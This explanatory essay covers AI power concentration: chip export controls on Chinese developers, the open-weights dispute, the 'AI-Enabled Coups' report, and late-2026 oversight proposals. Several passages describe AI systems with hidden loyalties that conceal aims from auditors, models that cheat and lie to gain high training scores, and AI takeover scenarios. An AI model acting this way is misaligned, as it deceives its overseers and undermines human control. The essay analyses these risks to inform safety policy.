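In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours grew to meet this demand. The US Commerce Department closed much of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

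The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses controlled chips to give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. It is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about seven months to perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January. The limit therefore allows modest projects but very little frontier model training.

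Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027, and Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose a Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its newest model would be ten months behind just before it was replaced, and seven months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, the average would be ten months. Other Chinese developers would release models in between, so the lag for open-weight models as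 a group would grow by less.

The rule could also concentrate ownership outside China. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies. A local firm trying to build a data centre might face a delay that an American cloud company would avoid.

In the longer run, however, restrictions can create competitors that the US government has less power over. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with the Chinese company Huawei to train on its chips. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year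 for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

Swanson and Tobin, in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, reported in January 2025 that earlier chip controls seemed to have pushed Chinese researchers to do more with fewer chips. Z.ai says a new design lets its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. A shortage of chips also helps explain why Chinese developers publish their models' weights, because companies elsewhere can then run the models for customers the developers have no capacity to serve. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now limit American companies' advantage.

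There is stronger evidence for a short-term delay than for long-term independence from foreign chips. Two developers' schedules have already slipped or may soon slip, while nobody has yet shown that Chinese chips can be used to train frontier models. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be the clearest sign that the controls had become much less effective.

### The dispute over open weights

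Open-weight models limit concentration because nobody needs the developer's permission to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say these warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competition.

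The critics have a good economic argument. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and a free alternative limits what they can charge. Safety rules can also take up a far larger share of a small developer's budget. A $20 million model test, for example, would equal about four and a half hours of Anthropic's current spending on computing, but it could exceed a small developer's whole budget. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would prohibit open weights altogether.

 

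Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or stop misuse after publication. Users can also remove the safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested one such danger by using Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The provider of a closed model could try to detect and block such work, but Z.ai can do nothing about copies that people have downloaded.

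Supporters of open weights value the same lack of control because it prevents any company from deciding who uses a model or how. Independent scientists also need to inspect and change the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The companies' motives don't settle the dispute, because sincere safety rules can still entrench large companies, and nobody can recall published weights, even if the people who point this out profit from doing so. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Those rules would bind Anthropic too, which counts against the idea that it only wants to burden others. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

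Delaying the release of open models would be a partial compromise. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in hacking, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same ability. A rule could apply the same tests to open and closed models and delay the publication of weights until defenders have had time to do this. This would work less well for biological weapons, because people can't patch their bodies as they patch software.

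### When a lead would last

A lead lasts if the leader improves faster than others can copy it. Recursive improvement could make the leader fast enough, and a chip shortage would help by preventing rivals from using what they had learned. The leader would also need to keep its methods secret and have no other developer close behind. The last condition is the most clearly unmet today, at least among released models.

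Keeping the best model internal would protect a company's lead from distillation, but it would also reduce sales, which help pay for computing. Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Sales of older models could cover some of that. Mills describes another possibility, in which companies keep frontier models internal and offer customers products built with them for business, science or mathematics. A company that sold discoveries instead of access could earn money from a model without letting competitors study it.

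Several measurements would show whether a lead was becoming durable:

| Measurement | Recent value | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a second developer to match the best released model | About a week in November 2026 | Many months, over several releases |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months in general ability, 6–7 in hacking | Growth in both months and index points |
| Largest developer's share of the computing power used by the top five | About 28% at the end of 2025 | One developer with more than half |
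| Gap between a developer's best internal and released models | Not public | A gap that widens with each generation |
| Number of employees who know what the best internal model can do | Not public | A falling number while AI does more of the research |

The two missing values matter most, because a company could move far ahead of its rivals in private while still appearing level with them. METR obtained some of this information from Anthropic, but an evaluator can't measure one developer's lead over another from only one developer's figures. The evaluator would need to know when each leading developer finished training its best model, how that model scored on the same tests as the others, and how much computing power the developer was using for research.

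## What could a small group do with that capability, and what would stop it?

A small group with much better AI than anyone else could try to seize control of a country, because AI could do the work that plotters have always needed other people to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger in detail. It considers systems well beyond those of early 2025, which outperform top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design and can also control robots. It argues that the most likely plotters are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even an established democracy could fall.

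### Why rulers have always needed help

Even dictators are limited by their need for soldiers, officials and workers to police cities, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. A ruler will not last long if enough of these people refuse orders.

The limit works best where people expect each other to refuse. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to lose. Elsewhere, plotters often win by convincing everyone that the coup is bound to succeed.

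AI workers could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. If robots replaced soldiers and software replaced officials, the leader's orders would no longer pass through people who might refuse them or tell a journalist. A strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could also replace the allies who helped with the takeover. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, a problem already seen in countries that depend on oil revenue.

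A leader would not have to replace everyone. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could order a close check of every opponent's tax returns and leave supporters alone.

### How many workers one project could command

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation it takes to match a human brain. They allow for 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and assume that AI will use computation as efficiently as a brain does. Each copy thinks at human speed but works all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times the hours of the average American worker.

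| Operations a second to match one person | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion |

Every row implies about 10^23 operations a second, or roughly 100 million H100 chips at full speed. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its chips each year from the 1.7 million it used at the end of 2025, it would reach that total in about three years, though factories might not be able to make the chips that fast. The estimate also leaves no chips for customers or for training new models.

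The world has the equivalent of about 20 million full-time researchers and developers. One project would control a quarter as many workers at the low end, and 25 times as many at 10^15 operations a second. The workers might also be unusually productive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite research in which exceptional workers produced 25 times as much as typical ones.

### Loyalty and access

The report identifies three risk factors: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

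AI systems could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning it. In one scenario, an army buys combat robots during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. The robots may then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. In a company, managers might reject ethical limits on AI engineers because they slow down the work.

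A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users and the law while secretly favouring one person. Experiments have already produced models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. The danger grows once AI designs its own successors, because one compromised generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and eventually to systems that a government or army buys. Foreign spies might also try to plant such a loyalty, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about company leaders who have replaced their human staff with AI.

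Exclusive access would give a few people better strategic advice, more hackers and better weapons designers than all their opponents have. Rising costs, secrecy and internal deployment already favour a few developers and could lead to such access. Leaders might also be able to hide this access, since in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do.

Each of these makes the others easier. A president with the best strategic AI could ask it how to persuade a legislature to accept an obedient robot army. A chief executive with the best AI researchers could more easily hide a disloyal system from outside auditors.

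### Could the group defeat everyone?

A successful coup would give the group control of one country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could also lead to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overcome all rivals combined, because very fast progress might let that country dominate the rest. The group would face several obstacles, which would hinder some plotters more than others.

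AI might design a new drone in an afternoon, but factories would still need time to make it. Suppose a company has 10,000 general-purpose robots and wants 10 million, which takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years if its robots and factories double every year, or two and a half years if they double every three months. That may be long enough for others to react, but they might not see a reason to. In one of the report's scenarios, a company openly builds a huge civilian robot industry and converts it to making weapons only when the government tries to break the company up.

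If armies already had many autonomous weapons, a small group could try to hack those instead of waiting to build its own. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of them, because they might share the same flaws. Slow weapons production therefore protects people less as armies automate.

States also command force, so a government can arrest executives, cut off a data centre's electricity or send in troops. The companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could stop doing so. These defences are strong against a company, at least until it has robots of its own, but they would not stop a head of state who already commands the police and the army. Such a leader would probably need a much smaller technical advantage than a company, because obedient AI soldiers and officials might be enough.

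Other countries with nuclear missiles could also threaten retaliation, even if their AI were years behind, so the group would have to neutralise those missiles to dominate the world. A rival that feared the group was close to neutralising its missiles might attack first, so an attempt at world domination could start a war.

Finally, several projects may have AI that is equally capable, as the best released models were in November 2026. Developers could then use their AI to repair the flaws that a plotter hoped to exploit and to expose the plotter's propaganda. This helps less if one government can give orders to all the developers. Spreading the technology is also risky, since widely available hacking tools would let a smaller conspiracy disrupt a government at a critical moment, even if it could not rule afterwards.

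A private group would probably gain a decisive advantage only if recursive improvement gave it a very large lead before anyone noticed. Taking over one country from inside its government requires much less.

### Would the AI obey?

A group that uses AI to seize power may lose that power to the AI. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but mainly lacked the aim of taking over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

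If he is right, the plotters may matter less than the AI they use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that the danger of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If people learn to align AI, a small group can align it to themselves. If alignment fails, only obvious misalignment would deter the group. If the AI seemed obedient, they might go ahead anyway, and their coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over.

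Coups are worth worrying about even if alignment is unsolved, because everyone outside the group loses power whether the group or its AI ends up in charge. This argument is less useful for judging how likely a lasting human dictatorship is, because the harder alignment turns out to be, the more likely the AI is to end up in charge.

Some protections work against both a person using AI to seize power and an AI pursuing bad aims of its own. An auditor searching for a hidden loyalty to a person might also find an aim the AI picked up by accident. But the two dangers can call for opposite designs. An AI that always accepts its developer's corrections is safer if its own aims are bad, but it is also more useful to a developer planning a coup. An AI that refuses orders it considers illegal could stop the coup, but it might also wrongly refuse a lawful order to shut down.

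### Rules and audits

Developers train their models to follow model specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want these specifications to require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or create hidden loyalties. A model that follows such rules should refuse a plain order to arrest the legislature. It would often fail to recognise a plot made up of legal steps, because lobbying for a bad purpose looks much like any other lobbying. If developers also kept records of how people used their models, reviewers could look for patterns across many conversations.

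Somebody also has to decide what an unclear rule means, and each obvious answer has a flaw:

- If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, the writer has too much power.
- If it obeys a committee, the committee could stage the coup. People would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but an AI trained to defer to the court might not.
- If it relies on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer might find a loophole.

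The report's most confident advice is to test models on a huge number of strange cases before they have much power.

Rules in a specification apply only to the models trained on them. A chief executive with access to a version without the rules could avoid them, so security has to restrict the most senior people too. A company could require several people to approve access to such a version. It could also take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that later tampering could be detected.

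Independent audits have the best chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings, training data and training code, because a disloyal model might behave perfectly in tests. Audits could still fail if one developer were so far ahead that outsiders did not know what to look for, or if the auditors relied on that developer's AI.

An audit also needs someone with the power to act on its findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of the company to the supervision of banks. David Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an alarming finding, subject to redactions, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

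### Sharing power more widely

Sharing access would directly reduce a small group's advantage, although some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. The report recommends different treatment for each kind:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and general intellectual work | The public where possible, otherwise staff, auditors and politicians of all parties |
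| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Many employees and the auditors who look for hidden loyalties |
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies watching |

Shared access would help most with strategy, because opponents could use an equally good AI to work out what a leader was trying to do. It would help less if chips were unequally distributed, because a legislature that could run a thousand copies of a model could not keep up with a president who could run a million.

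Governments can also buy from several suppliers, so that one disloyal system does not control every weapon. If an army bought its robots equally from four suppliers, a plotter who controlled one supplier would have a quarter of them. That could still be enough to seize power if the other robots did nothing, just as a few battalions have sometimes been enough. People the plotter did not control would have to order the other robots to intervene. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, or one developer could compromise them all.

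A leader planning a coup could try to remove many of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and that powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also suspect that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance arose. This argument is persuasive for protections put in place early, but weaker in an emergency, when a government can say there is no time for them.

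Fear of a coup can also encourage one, because a group that expects its opponents to misuse AI might put its own allies in charge of the AI companies and call that a safeguard. Protections that share power among several groups are therefore better than ones that depend on finding a trustworthy person.

### Staff who speak out

Employees may see misconduct that auditors miss. The report recommends giving them secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. It also suggests that AI systems should alert several independent parties if anyone asks them to help with a coup. This could become important once few human employees are left.

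A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to protect staff. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also described a breach of trust beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

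The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the firings would make the remaining staff afraid to raise concerns.

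Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Mowshowitz found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people had not seen the evidence either. A written rule on what staff may tell an approved auditor would have protected the researchers if they had followed it and given OpenAI something to point to if they had not. An independent body would still have to judge disputes, since a company under investigation has a stake in the outcome.

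### The measures of late 2026

Most of the measures that companies and politicians announced in late 2026 are about accidents, though some would also affect concentrated power.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on accidents | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Useful if the auditors are good | Small, mainly through board oversight |
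| Three proposals in Congress | None is law | Potentially large | Limits companies but strengthens the government |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way | Very small | Very small |
| Waiting periods before AI research | 14-day experiment at Anthropic, longer periods proposed | Moderate if long and universal | Moderate, by slowing a leader's gains |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed | Potentially large | Uncertain, since they limit models rather than owners |

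President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It calls for four layers of control at developers: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and the board committees aim to have met.

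The accord's main weakness is that each company can choose how to comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. It also creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The dangers listed in the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. An auditor could check for all the listed dangers without checking whether a model was loyal to the chief executive. The board committee is the part most relevant to concentrated power, but it would be weak in a company whose chief executive controls enough votes to replace the board.

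The proposals in Congress would have legal force. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

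Evaluators inside a company could notice exclusive access and internal misuse, which approval before release would miss. A government power to block models would restrain a reckless executive, but a president who controlled the regulator could use it to favour loyal companies. Amodei supports this power but wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also supports it, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is immature.

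### How much time the slowdowns buy

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

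Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week delay, so most of that time is not lost. Outsiders also cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October stock market filing, and that its products still came out on schedule. The post still argues that Anthropic moved the training run, because false statements to investors carry legal risks.

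Waiting periods look more useful. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group modelled how far each rule would push back two milestones if it stayed in force while AI sped up research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
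|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These medians are very uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A universal waiting period would also make it harder for a leader to use one good model to build a better one before its rivals could respond. But the leader could still use the model for other things during the wait, such as strategy, and Anthropic's rule exempts work on safety and security. If only one company waited, its rivals would gain on it.

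Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing AI development for many years. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland's group also wants to change who holds power. According to Axios, the group's plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

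OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first test should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options.

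Such limits would mainly guard against loss of control. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would also stop a leader from having an adviser vastly cleverer than everyone else's, but not from running a hundred million copies of a model just below the limit. Perplexity could also fail to reflect some progress, because training with rewards can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

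### One central project or several?

Some people want the United States to combine its frontier AI work in one state-backed project. This would end the race between American companies, which gives each a reason to cut corners. The project could spend more on safety, and one well-guarded site would be easier to protect from theft than several. The project would also be easier to pause, because one order would be enough.

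Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept these advantages but advise against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would know much more than anyone else about creating and detecting hidden loyalties, so nobody could check its work properly. It would have no competitors to push it into sharing its best systems. The army and the rest of the government would also depend on the same AI, so one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect them all at once.

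Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose three developers have similar abilities, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty in another's system. If one of them builds such a system, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two notices. But if each developer also has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single project that is equally careful. A race between the developers could make that difference larger.

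Companies have an obvious interest in this argument. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power, which is also a case for leaving OpenAI independent. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who have no frontier company to protect, make much the same case.

Several projects under common rules seem better than one, because common rules can reduce racing while rivals still check each other. Mandatory audits and a universal waiting period would provide some of the caution that supporters of a central project want. The case for centralisation would be stronger if theft proved impossible to prevent at several sites, or if the companies could not agree on a pace and no government could impose one. Neither arrangement would do much to stop a small group from using a cheap method that doesn't need a large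 data centre.

If a government does create a central project, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee it. They think no official should be able to direct it alone, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its systems. They also suggest a treaty like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic weapons against another country without the other's consent. A similar promise about AI would be harder to verify, because a government could misuse an AI adviser for years without anyone abroad noticing.
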